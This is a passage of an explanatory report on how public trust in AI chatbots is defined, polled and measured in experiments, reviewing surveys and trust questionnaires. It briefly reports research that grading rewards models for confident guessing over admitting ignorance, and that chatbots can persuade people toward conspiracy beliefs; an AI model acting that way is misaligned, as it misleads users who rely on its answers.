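# Public trust in AI chatbots as a source of reliable information: how it is measured and how experiments shift it

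## What it means to trust a chatbot for information

Public trust in AI chatbots is how willing people are to rely on programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for information. Pollsters measure it with survey questions, and researchers use experiments to test what raises or lowers it. Both sometimes use "trust" loosely, so two results that seem to conflict may concern different things.

An AI chatbot replies in ordinary language to what a user types or says. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model that developers first train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and then train further to give helpful answers. The first stage readily produces fluent writing, because grammatical patterns recur throughout the text, but it teaches facts less reliably. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,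 2026) shows that, in a simplified setting, a model that has completed only this stage will get wrong at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, but it will rarely get a country's capital wrong. Later training removes many of these errors. However, developers mostly grade models on the share of questions they answer correctly, which makes guessing a better strategy than answering "I don't know". When the same researchers asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each confidently gave a different wrong answer.

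The wording of a chatbot's answer is a weak guide to its accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models that anyone can download on 142 factual questions, each asked in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge is a reason for caution, but the lack of one offers little reassurance. The questions were deliberately awkward, so these error rates may not apply to the chatbots most people use. The weak link between tone and accuracy is more worrying, because users who cannot check an answer often have little but its tone to judge it by.

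### Depending on something that might fail

Most researchers of trust in AI use, directly or indirectly, a definition from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters, and is willing to depend on that without being able to monitor or control it. Trust in this sense is needed only where there is risk. Someone who asks a chatbot for a film title to settle an argument needs little trust because they have almost nothing to lose, and so does someone who looks up every answer afterwards, because checking removes most of the risk.

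In their model, trust rests on three beliefs about the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others. A junior employee might think a senior colleague is very capable and honest, but still not confess a mistake to her because he has no reason to think she would protect him.

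Benevolence is difficult to apply to chatbots. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models (2025)*, a survey of how researchers define trustworthiness, reports the concern that calling technology benevolent treats it as a person. Pritchard (2026) goes further in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, arguing that trusting a person as an informant requires at least that they present what they believe to be true. On his account, a chatbot has no beliefs, so it is closer to a thermometer than to a person who lies. Mayer and colleagues made a similar distinction three decades earlier, noting that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it.

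Their definition, however, covers any party that the truster *perceives* as acting with volition, and people can perceive volition whether or not it is there. Lalot and Bertram (2024), in *When the bot walks the talk*, tested the model on an imaginary chatbot with 313 participants in two pilot studies and 1,001 in the main one. Perceived ability and integrity were associated with trust. Benevolence mattered less, as long as the other two were present, according to Kern (2025) in *Conversing with chatbots*, the University of Basel's account of the work. Participants credited these traits to the chatbot itself and not only to the company behind it. However, they only read sample exchanges and imagined having their own. Mayer and colleagues expected benevolence to matter more as a relationship develops, so a short encounter with an imaginary chatbot is poorly suited to detecting its effect.

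A more workable reading replaces benevolence with purpose, so that nobody has to settle whether the machine cares about anyone. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) recount in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that Lee and See, whose definition of trust in automation is now the most common one in research on AI, kept the idea of three grounds for trust but made them performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers developed it). Judging purpose means asking whose interests the developer, or whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions, had in mind. Gulati and Oliver (2026) suggest something similar in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* when they liken chatbots to skilled salespeople rather than companions. This reading also helps to sort warnings. A notice about factual mistakes bears on ability, while a notice that someone may have instructed the chatbot to persuade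 bears on purpose, and a reader could accept either one and dismiss the other.

### Trust and its neighbours

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and it advises against it. Her trust is her willingness to follow that advice without checking it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice, in this case by not taking the ibuprofen. Message credibility is how accurate and believable she finds this one answer. The chatbot's trustworthiness is how reliable it actually is on such questions, whatever she thinks of it. She may also believe that AI is good or bad for society, and with either belief she could have any level of trust in the drug advice.

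Researchers agree that most of these distinctions are needed, even where they dispute the details. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, include the distinction between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour among their six principles. Mayer and colleagues hold that willingness involves no risk until a person acts on it. They wanted researchers to measure willingness with a survey and action as real behaviour. Message credibility needs to be treated separately because people judge what they read partly on its content. The usual ways of judging a source also do not transfer neatly to chatbots. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots pose a new problem.

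Ferrario (2025) describes philosophers' long debate about trust as converging on the idea that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. The usual evidence for that factor is how people react when they are let down. In an example from an article in The Conversation, a friend who forgets to water the tulips has betrayed you, while a sprinkler that fails has only disappointed you. For Pritchard, trustworthiness also requires more than reliability. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100 but nearly jams on every jump is reliable but not trustworthy, because it could so easily fail, and he thinks the same is true of chatbots.

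People who answer a survey question about "reliable information" are probably thinking of the odds of getting a right answer. Researchers can check those odds against an answer key, but they cannot as easily check how close a correct answer came to being wrong. The odds of a right answer are a good enough measure of trustworthiness to support the practical point that Scharowski and colleagues stress, which is that trust is worth having when it matches how trustworthy the system is, and that distrust of a bad system is a success. Whether a fall in trust is good or bad therefore depends on how trustworthy the chatbot is.

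Trust in any of these senses can also be general or specific. General trust is how far a person trusts AI chatbots as a class, and specific trust is how far they trust the particular chatbot they just used. Someone can find one chatbot reliable for months and still think that chatbots generally make things up. Mayer and colleagues built their model for specific trust, between one truster and one identifiable other party. They also included a "propensity to trust", a stable trait that matters most before any information about the other party is available. General trust in chatbots is broader than trust in one product but narrower than this propensity, and it is presumably the starting point when a person opens an unfamiliar chatbot.

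Something a user learns about one chatbot or one conversation may also change her trust in chatbots generally. Such a change is a spillover. For example, a user who learns that one chatbot misled her may become warier of all of them. A person who has only ever used ChatGPT may find it hard to separate her trust in ChatGPT from her trust in chatbots generally, and may well give the same answer to questions about each.

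### Three people a survey could misread

A person who uses a chatbot every day can honestly tell a pollster that she distrusts chatbots without contradicting herself. Mayer and colleagues noted that people cooperate without trust when little is at stake, when some outside control keeps the other party in line, or when they have no good alternative. Pritchard gives the example of a client who relies on a slapdash tax adviser, knowing that the adviser's boss audits the work. The daily user may check the chatbot's answers herself, or use it only to tidy up emails. In Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model, a person acts when trust exceeds the perceived risk, so a trivial task needs very little trust. She may also have taken the pollster's question to be about the companies or about AI in society.

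She is probably not typical. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 people with follow-up interviews, found that frequent users trusted the chatbot more. Use may build trust, or people who trust chatbots may use them more. In either case, the number of people who use chatbots doesn't show how many trust them.

A man might happily cook from a chatbot's recipes but never ask it about an election. For Mayer and colleagues, trust ordinarily works this way because ability is specific to a domain. They wrote that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone adds "to do what?" Users in the same small survey trusted ChatGPT for summaries, coding and looking things up, but not for citing references. Ramrath, Scharmann and colleagues review earlier research which found that people think algorithms are better suited to objective matters than to subjective ones.

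With politics, however, the man might accept that the chatbot knows the candidates' records perfectly well but suspect it of slanting them, which is a doubt about its integrity or purpose rather than its ability. A single general question about trust may not distinguish him from a neighbour who trusts chatbots moderately on every subject, since both will probably choose a number in the middle. A warning about political bias could then lower the neighbour's trust in chatbots on politics but not the man's, because he has none to begin with.

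In the last case, a man reads a chatbot's statement that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. He finds it entirely credible because he learned it at school. He has not trusted the chatbot, since his belief never depended on it. To test his trust, researchers would have to ask what he would do with an answer that he could not judge or that contradicted him. If they test a warning using facts that most participants already know, credibility ratings may hardly change even if the warning affects trust.

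### How experiments detect a change in trust

Suppose researchers want to know whether a one-line warning that chatbots make mistakes lowers general trust. They recruit 1,000 people and measure trust on a scale from 0 to 100. (The numbers here are invented.)

Random assignment means that chance decides which group each person joins. For example, a computer flips a virtual coin for each person, and those who get heads read the warning. Without random assignment, the researchers might end up comparing heavy users, who see such notices constantly, with people who have never opened a chatbot. The warning is the treatment, and the people who don't receive it form the control group. They might instead read a neutral line about when the chatbot first came out. With groups this large, if average trust differs between them by more than chance would produce, the warning caused the difference.

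Measuring trust before and after means asking each person the same question twice, for example at the start of the session and again after the warning or the neutral line. This shows how much each person's trust changed, and it makes small shifts easier to detect, because people differ from one another far more than a single sentence is likely to change them. A control group is still needed. If trust falls by four points among those who read the warning and by one point among those who did not, the warning accounts for three points, and the other point may come simply from taking a survey about AI. One drawback is that repeating the question can reveal to participants what the researchers hope to see.

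A standardized effect, written *d*, puts results from different scales on a common footing. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the treatment group averages 52, the control group 55 and the standard deviation is 20, then

*d* = (52 − 55) / 20 = −0.15.

This effect is below 0.2, the usual rule of thumb for a small effect. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read the warning would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who did not about 54% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

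A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. With 500 people in each group and only the second measurement to go on, the 95% interval around the three-point drop runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The researchers can be fairly sure that trust fell, and much less sure by how much. With 100 people in each group, the same three-point drop would come with an interval from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of 2.5. They would have to report no detectable effect, which is a weaker statement than no effect, and readers often take the one for the other. (The 95% refers to the method: over many repeated studies, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value.)

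Researchers preregister a study by publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they know the results. They might state, for example, that they will compare only average general trust between two groups. This makes it harder to try twenty comparisons and publish the one that worked. Before scoring any answers, Sadi and colleagues filed a prediction that models would be wrong at least 15 percentage points more often on incomplete specialist questions than on complete general ones. The gap was 38 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 23 to 52. They also listed nine departures from their plan, including reclassifying 247 replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer, many of which the raters had marked as errors.

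## What polls ask and what they find

Polls from 2026 put trust in AI chatbots as low as 7% and as high as 69%, and both figures are sound. The low figure is the share of US adults who put a lot of trust in what chatbots tell them about the government. The high figure is the share who trust AI at least a fair amount on physical health, among people who already ask it about that subject. Poll results differ mostly because the pollsters asked about different subjects, offered different answers or counted different people.

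### A question that pollsters repeated

The best evidence of change over time comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. For *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the centre interviewed 1,036 US adults between 29 July and 10 August and asked how confident they were that "information from artificial intelligence, chatbots or search results, is reliable and factual". 9% were extremely or very confident, 41% somewhat confident, 30% not very confident and 19% not at all confident.

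The centre had asked the same question at the same time of year in 2024. Between the two polls, the share who were not confident fell from 64% to 49%. With about 1,000 people in each poll and a margin of error of about four points, the true fall was probably between 9 and 21 points. Most of the shift was into "somewhat confident", which rose from 30% to 41%, while the two highest answers together rose from 5% to 9%. A poll in October 2023 found 61% not confident, but it asked about "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Bing Chat" and left out search results, so it gives only a rough idea of what the later question would have found that year.

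The answer "somewhat confident" is hard to classify. Half of Americans trust information from AI if that answer counts as trust, and 9% do if it doesn't.

The same 1,036 people also answered differently when the subject or the phrasing changed. Only 29% had at least a moderate amount of trust in chatbots for information about the government, including 7% who had "a great deal" or "quite a bit". But 59% thought chatbots' results were at least sometimes "based on factual information", including 16% who thought they always or often were. These results may be consistent, since an answer can draw on facts and still be slanted. Chatbots ranked last for information about the government, but Americans also had little trust in other sources. The share with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust was 11% for federal agencies, 12% for social media and 27% for public broadcasters.

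Both figures had also risen since 2024, from 3% and 8%, although AP-NORC had added ChatGPT and Claude as examples in the question behind the second. Asking about AI search instead of chatbots made little difference. People were equally likely to think each was always or often factual, and slightly less likely to think AI search rarely or never was (36%, against 41% for chatbots).

The survey's apparent rise in trust is an artefact of asking about a different product and a different election. In 2024 AP-NORC asked how far people trusted an AI chatbot for accurate information about the outcome of the presidential election, and 7% chose one of the top two answers. In 2026 it asked about "AI-powered search results" and the midterms, and 15% did. The press release, AP-NORC (2026), reports these figures as a rise in the *use* of AI search results. That looks like a mistake, because the figures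 match the trust question and the published results include no question about how often people use AI search.

### Trust "some of the time"

In May 2026, the survey company Verasight published *How people are using AI while trust lags*, which reports a survey of 1,000 US adults that it had conducted more than a year earlier, on 9–15 April 2025. Verasight asked them "how much of the time" they thought they could "trust artificial intelligence (AI) to provide correct information". About 12% answered none of the time, 51% some of the time, 29% most of the time, 6% just about always and 3% always.

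Verasight wrote in its summary that 51% of respondents trust AI "only some of the time", but the answer they chose was "some of the time". Someone who thinks AI is right one time in ten could choose that answer, and so could someone who thinks it is right four times in ten. 38% trust AI at least most of the time and 88% trust it at least some of the time, so the share counted as trusting AI depends on the cutoff.

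The question also measures something slightly different from AP-NORC's. Respondents estimate how often AI gets things right, which is closer to guessing how trustworthy it is than to being willing to depend on it.

A Census Bureau survey from June 2025 gave a much lower figure. beSpacific's *How many Americans are using AI and how?*, citing an analysis by the data organisation USAFacts, reports that 35% of households used AI to find information but only 14% of people trusted that information. Because the first figure is a share of households and the second is a share of people, the difference between them is not the share who use AI without trusting it.

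### News

The widest international figures come from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, reports that 20% of people globally trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users.

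"Users" here almost certainly means people who get news from chatbots, rather than everyone who uses one. About 10% of respondents get news from a chatbot each week. If 44% of that group and 17% of everyone else express trust, the overall rate is 20%, which is what the institute found. If a third of respondents had counted as users, the overall rate would have been about 26%.

Pew Research Center has asked Americans about chatbots and news in two different ways. Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports a survey of 5,153 adults on 18–24 August 2025, in which 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults on 17–23 February 2026, which dealt mainly with use and with AI's expected effects. In that survey, about half of adults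 used chatbots, and 13% used them to get news.

The 9% and 13% figures, from surveys six months apart, do not establish that use of chatbots for news grew. The August survey asked how often people used them for news, and a quarter of adults did so at least rarely. Some of the "rarely" group would presumably say yes if simply asked whether they use chatbots for news, so the 13% is compatible with growth, no change or even a fall. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports that, of 1,690 adults, 19% use them for news at least sometimes and 61% never do. The 19% may reflect real growth since Pew's August survey, or a different panel and a different list of news sources.

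In Pew's August survey, a third of people who get news from chatbots found it difficult to tell what was true, 24% found it easy and 42% weren't sure. About half at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate.

### Health, cooking and politics

The clearest comparison between subjects comes from a poll that is now more than two years old. In June 2024 KFF, an American health policy organisation, asked adults how far they trusted chatbots to provide reliable information on four subjects. For practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance, 54% trusted chatbots at least "a fair amount", compared with 48% for technology, 29% for health and 19% for politics. Because the same people answered on the same scale, the 35-point gap between practical tasks and politics must come from the subject. This fits Mayer and colleagues' view that trust depends on the task.

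Poll results on a single subject can vary with the phrasing. In KFF's 2024 poll, 29% trusted chatbots to provide reliable health information, while 36% were very or somewhat confident that health information from chatbots was accurate.

KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) describes a newer health poll of 1,343 adults, conducted between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Of those who had used AI for physical health in the past year, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. For mental health, the figure among users was 62%. Among all adults, about a third trusted it for physical health and 23% for mental health, according to Health Populi's *Consumers using AI for health* (2026).

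Among all adults, trust in AI on health went from 29% to about 33% between KFF's two polls, a difference that could easily be chance. The polls also reported trust among users, at 36% in the first and 69% in the second, but those figures describe different groups. The 36% is for everyone who had ever used or interacted with AI, about two-thirds of adults in 2024, including people who used it only for tasks such as editing photographs. The 69% is for the 29% of adults who had asked AI about their physical health.

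Polls also measure whether users like the answers, which is different from whether they trust them. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports for Pew that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that in KFF's poll, 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, though only 19% were very satisfied. The 92% figure is 23 points higher than the share who trusted AI on the subject.

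### Younger adults

Younger people use chatbots more than older people, but they are not more trusting in every respect. In Pew's February survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, against 28% of older adults. KFF found in 2024 that adults under 50 were somewhat more confident in the accuracy of chatbots' health information. Yet 59% of under-30s who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults may encounter more errors because they spend more time with chatbots, or they may be better at noticing them.

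Younger adults are also more pessimistic about AI in general. According to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), 48% of adults under 30 in Pew's survey expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

The table gives the main results from lowest to highest.

| Pollster and field dates | Subject | Whose answers | What counts as trust | Share |
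|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, Jul–Aug 2026 | Chatbots on the government | All US adults | A great deal or quite a bit | 7% |
| AP-NORC, Jul–Aug 2026 | Chatbots or AI search, any subject | All US adults | Extremely or very confident | 9% |
| KFF, Jun 2024 | Chatbots on politics | All US adults | At least a fair amount | 19% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 report | News from chatbots | Everyone, global | Trusts it | 20% |
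| KFF, Jun 2024 | Chatbots on health | All US adults | At least a fair amount | 29% |
| Health Populi on KFF, Feb–Mar 2026 | AI on physical health | All US adults | At least a fair amount | About 33% |
| Verasight, Apr 2025 | AI, any subject | All US adults | Most of the time or more | 38% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 report | News from chatbots | Users | Trusts it | 44% |
| AP-NORC, Jul–Aug 2026 | Chatbots or AI search, any subject | All US adults | At least somewhat confident | 50% |
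| KFF, Jun 2024 | Chatbots on practical tasks | All US adults | At least a fair amount | 54% |
| KFF, Feb–Mar 2026 | AI on physical health | People who used it for that | At least a fair amount | 69% |
| Verasight, Apr 2025 | AI, any subject | All US adults | At least some of the time | 88% |

Polls put trust at 29% in June 2024, 38% in April 2025, 14% in the Census Bureau's survey two months later, 69% in March 2026 and 9% that August. Public opinion did not swing this widely. The figures differ because each pollster took a reasonable measurement of something slightly different.

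Polls would be much easier to compare if they asked about the same subject and used the same answer scale, but some differences would remain. Pollsters recruit people in different ways, and earlier questions can affect how people answer later ones. People may rate a chatbot lower when it is listed beside public radio than when it appears alone. AP-NORC's repeated question avoids most of these problems, but it has been asked only twice so far.

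### How use can grow while trust stays low

Between June 2024 and May 2026, the share of US adults who used AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% to 29%, while the share who never did fell from 63% to 41%. The later figures come from KFF (2026), which surveyed 2,480 adults. As far as KFF's polls can show, trust in AI on health barely changed over roughly the same period.

Many uses of chatbots require little trust. Fortune (2024) quotes Jim Duggan, a 68-year-old in Alabama who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never have asked a chatbot about the coming presidential election, because "I just don't think AI produces truth."

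People also have reasons to use a chatbot that have little to do with its accuracy. Of those who had asked AI about health in KFF's March poll, 65% cited getting quick information as a major reason, and 36% cited feeling more comfortable looking things up privately. About one in five said they could not afford to see a professional, and a similar share said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care, so lack of access may be associated with both more use and slightly more trust. Even so, 31% of those who used AI for physical health, or about 9% of all adults, did not trust it on health.

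Some sceptical users may check what they read. The Reuters Institute found that people who click through from a chatbot to the original news story are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify it, though this is self-reported. But in KFF's March poll, 42% of those who had asked AI about physical health did not follow up with a professional, nor did 58% of those who had asked about mental health. It is unclear whether the sceptics were the ones who followed up.

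AI can also reach people who never set out to use it, and they can read what it writes without deciding to trust it. Six in ten adults in Pew's February survey read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had.

Overall trust also changes slowly while users are a minority. On the Reuters Institute's figures, if the share of people who get news from chatbots doubled from 10% to 20%, and users and non-users each kept their present level of trust, overall trust would rise from 20% to 22%. If the new users instead kept the level of trust they had as non-users, overall trust would stay at 20% and average trust among users would fall.

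Trust in chatbots for information about the government is low but has grown. In AP-NORC's polls, strong trust in that information rose from 3% to 7% over two years, while daily use of chatbots to get it rose from 6% to 11%.

### Why users trust chatbots more

Users report more trust than non-users in every poll here that compares them, but this doesn't show that using AI increases trust, because people who already trusted it may be more likely to use it. In KFF's March poll, 29% of adults had used AI for physical health, and 69% of them trusted it on health, compared with 18% of the rest, according to Medical Economics' *1 in 3 adults now turn to AI for health advice* (2026).

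A single poll cannot show whether people who use AI trusted it more to begin with, came to trust it more by using it, or both. KFF would have got these numbers if using AI changed nobody's trust, but about 61% of the adults who trusted AI on health had tried it, compared with about 13% of those who didn't. It would also have got them if people who went on to use AI began no more trusting than anyone else, at 18%, and using it raised their trust to 69%.

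Some evidence suggests that trust comes before use. Texas 2036 found that 65% of people who used AI for health gave as one reason that its information seemed as reliable as a health care provider's. However, people who explain their reasons afterwards may be describing their current opinion rather than the one they held at the time. Non-users surveyed by Pew also cited accuracy as a major reason for staying away, although lack of interest was the most common.

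Someone who tries a chatbot for news, catches it inventing a quotation and gives up will count as a non-user in a survey of weekly use. When such people quit, average trust rises among the remaining users and may fall among non-users, so experience could be making some people less trusting while the gap between the groups widens. KFF's question covers the past year, so someone who gave up would still count as a user for a while after quitting.

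Some other characteristic, such as interest in news, could also raise both use and trust. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The institute found more use in countries with more trust, but those countries may also differ in the age of their populations, press freedom or how people usually get their news. To measure how use affects trust, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they start using a chatbot or, better, choose at random who starts.

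## How well trust questions and scales measure trust

Pollsters usually measure trust with a single question, while experimenters use anywhere from one to 20. One clearly worded question is usually enough to show whether trust differs between two large, randomly assigned groups, but it is much worse at showing which belief about the chatbot changed. Longer questionnaires help with that, but they don't make up for asking about the wrong thing or at the wrong time.

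### Single questions

The shortest measure is a single statement that people agree or disagree with. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, used "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT", with seven possible answers. *Just the Facts* (2026), which reports experiments on chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, used the same statement with "new" added before "AI technologies". Its answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

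This statement leaves out what ChatGPT is trusted to do, which Mayer and colleagues wanted specified. One person may agree because ChatGPT writes good code, and another because it explained a blood test. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which probably makes a population look more trusting than it is. That matters less in an experiment, because random assignment spreads these people roughly evenly across the groups.

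People who reported more trust in AI on this statement were also more easily persuaded in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, whether the chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory. For each additional standard deviation of trust, the gap in belief change between the group that heard arguments for the theory and the group that heard arguments against it widened by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale.

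DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked a more specific question. They wanted to know how much people trusted AI chatbots "to give you reliable information on topics you care about", with five answers from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". This names both the object and the task, although everyone cares about different topics. (One list in their supplement describes the measure as trust in AI "to complete important tasks", which would be another question, but the full wording is about reliable information.)

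Researchers disagree about whether a single question is enough to measure trust. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, think it may be enough if it has the form "Do you trust X to do Y?" and Y is specific. By that standard, DiGiuseppe and Robison's question is better than the one-line statement. Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against single questions, partly because each team tends to write its own, so the results can't be compared. They did use one themselves to check how risky people found their videos.

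Averaging several questions does not give a better measure of trust in chatbots if the questions concern different things. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI technology by averaging responses to four "I trust" statements, about chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. Someone who becomes warier of robots would score lower on this index without trusting ChatGPT any less.

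### Questionnaires

Two different questionnaires go by the name "Trust in Automation". Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the older one in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, such as "The AI is dependable", and five are negative, such as "The AI is deceptive". The original statements were about "the system", and researchers who study AI usually just replace that with "the AI".

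The newer questionnaire, by Moritz Körber, has 19 statements. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists its five parts as reliability and competence, understanding, familiarity, the intentions of the developers, and trust itself. Versions for AI include statements such as "AI systems work reliably" and "AI developers care about the well-being of users like me". Familiarity is an odd measure of trust, since a person can know a chatbot well and think it useless.

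In the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), people rate how well single words and short phrases, rather than full statements, describe a robot, a program or a person. Malle and Ullman chose these terms based on how ordinary people group words about trust. In the study behind the current version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into piles and named the piles. The most common names were "competent", "dependable", "moral", "honest" and "caring", which became five subscales of four items each.

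Two of the subscales make up the performance part. *Making an agent's trust stable* (2023) lists eight words for this part, with a scale from 0 to 7: reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent, competent, skilled, capable and meticulous. The moral part covers whether the other party is ethical, transparent and benevolent. People can also answer "Does Not Fit", for example if they agree with Pritchard that a chatbot is more like a thermometer than a person.

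Measuring the parts of trust separately is useful because they can move in opposite directions. In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), people rated a robot as less reliable and competent but more benevolent after interacting with it. A single total score would have hidden much of this, and with chatbots it could hide whether a warning had changed beliefs about ability or about purpose.

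People do not always separate the parts of trust clearly, however. Malle and Ullman report that the MDMT's subscales often correlate above 0.5 and that statistical analysis typically finds two groups of answers rather than five. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports a similar problem with an 11-item scale based on Mayer and colleagues' three beliefs. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so the researchers merged them. But Malle and Ullman also report that information about an agent's kindness changes scores on the MDMT's benevolence subscale more than on the others, so people can tell the parts apart when they have a reason to. It is less certain that they do so while using a machine. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the MDMT was validated in online studies and that this validation may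 not carry over to real interactions.

### A test with right and wrong answers

A trust scale should at least give a higher score to a system that works than to one that fails. Scharowski and colleagues tested two scales this way in a preregistered experiment with 1,485 US adults: Jian's questionnaire and a newer scale by Hoffman and colleagues, which has eight statements rated from 1 to 5.

Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two AIs, randomly chosen, worked and the other failed. The working chatbot answered basic questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The failing one said, for example, that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The working car drove safely through a city, while the failing one did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in both questionnaires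 after each video.

| Average score | Chatbot, right answers | Chatbot, wrong answers | Car, safe | Car, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, trust items (1–7) | 4.53 | 1.78 | 4.13 | 1.86 |
| Jian, distrust items (1–7) | 2.13 | 4.60 | 2.63 | 4.69 |
| Hoffman, all items (1–5) | 3.55 | 1.73 | 3.14 | 1.65 |

Both questionnaires easily distinguished the two chatbots, but the difference between them was large, at about 2.1 standard deviations on Jian's trust items. The invented warning in the first section of this report lowered trust by only 0.15 standard deviations, and the questionnaires may miss a change that small.

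The researchers also checked whether the answers to each questionnaire fit together as they should if every item reflects one underlying opinion. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is good, Hoffman's scale scored 0.986. It fit well in all four situations, apart from one weak result for the chatbot that gave right answers. Jian's questionnaire scored only 0.887, but its fit improved to 0.961 when the researchers scored trust and distrust separately and dropped two items. The item "I am familiar with the AI" had little to do with the rest, and "I am wary of the AI" belonged equally to both scores, perhaps because a wary user may simply be careful.

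The repaired version of Jian's scale still fitted the data poorly on a second index, scoring 0.110, where lower is better and the usual limit is 0.06. When the researchers looked at each situation separately, it fitted reasonably well only for the chatbot that gave wrong answers. The results therefore support Hoffman's scale but only partly support Jian's.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the 12-item questionnaire in two studies across a range of AI applications. They judged it a valid and reliable measure of trust in AI, though often too long for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly. Scharowski and colleagues agree that it gives consistent answers and distinguishes good AI from bad, but they object to adding all 12 items into one total.

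### One dimension or two

If trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, someone who trusts a chatbot more must distrust it less, but if they are separate, she can have a lot of both. Scharowski and colleagues describe a user who happily lets a chatbot write poems but double-checks every scientific reference it gives. On a single scale from distrust to trust, she might choose the midpoint, as might someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's question uses such a scale, so it would not distinguish between them.

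In the video experiment, trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.67, which is strong but well short of −1. The two scores also correlated differently with emotions. Trust correlated with positive emotions at 0.40, while distrust correlated with them at only −0.14 and with negative emotions at 0.46. The researchers recommend separate scores but acknowledge that their design cannot show whether trust has one dimension or two.

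Their caution is justified, because all of Jian's distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive. Some participants skim the items or agree with nearly all of them, which can make the two sets seem to measure different things even when both reflect one opinion. Hoffman's scale can't settle the question either, because only one of its eight items is negative.

Another possibility is that the two scores separate ability from purpose, because several distrust items concern bad intentions ("The AI behaves in an underhanded manner") while several trust items concern performance. However, "The AI has integrity" grouped with the trust items, and distrust more than doubled when a chatbot got simple facts wrong, which does not suggest bad intentions. Two scores work better than one for Jian's questionnaire, but that does not establish that trust and distrust are different things.

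### Cronbach's alpha

A reliable scale gives consistent answers. Researchers most often report its reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which compares how much people differ on each item with how much they differ on the total:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Here *k* is the number of items, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose five people rate a chatbot from 1 to 5 on three items.

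| Person | Reliable | Dependable | Accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
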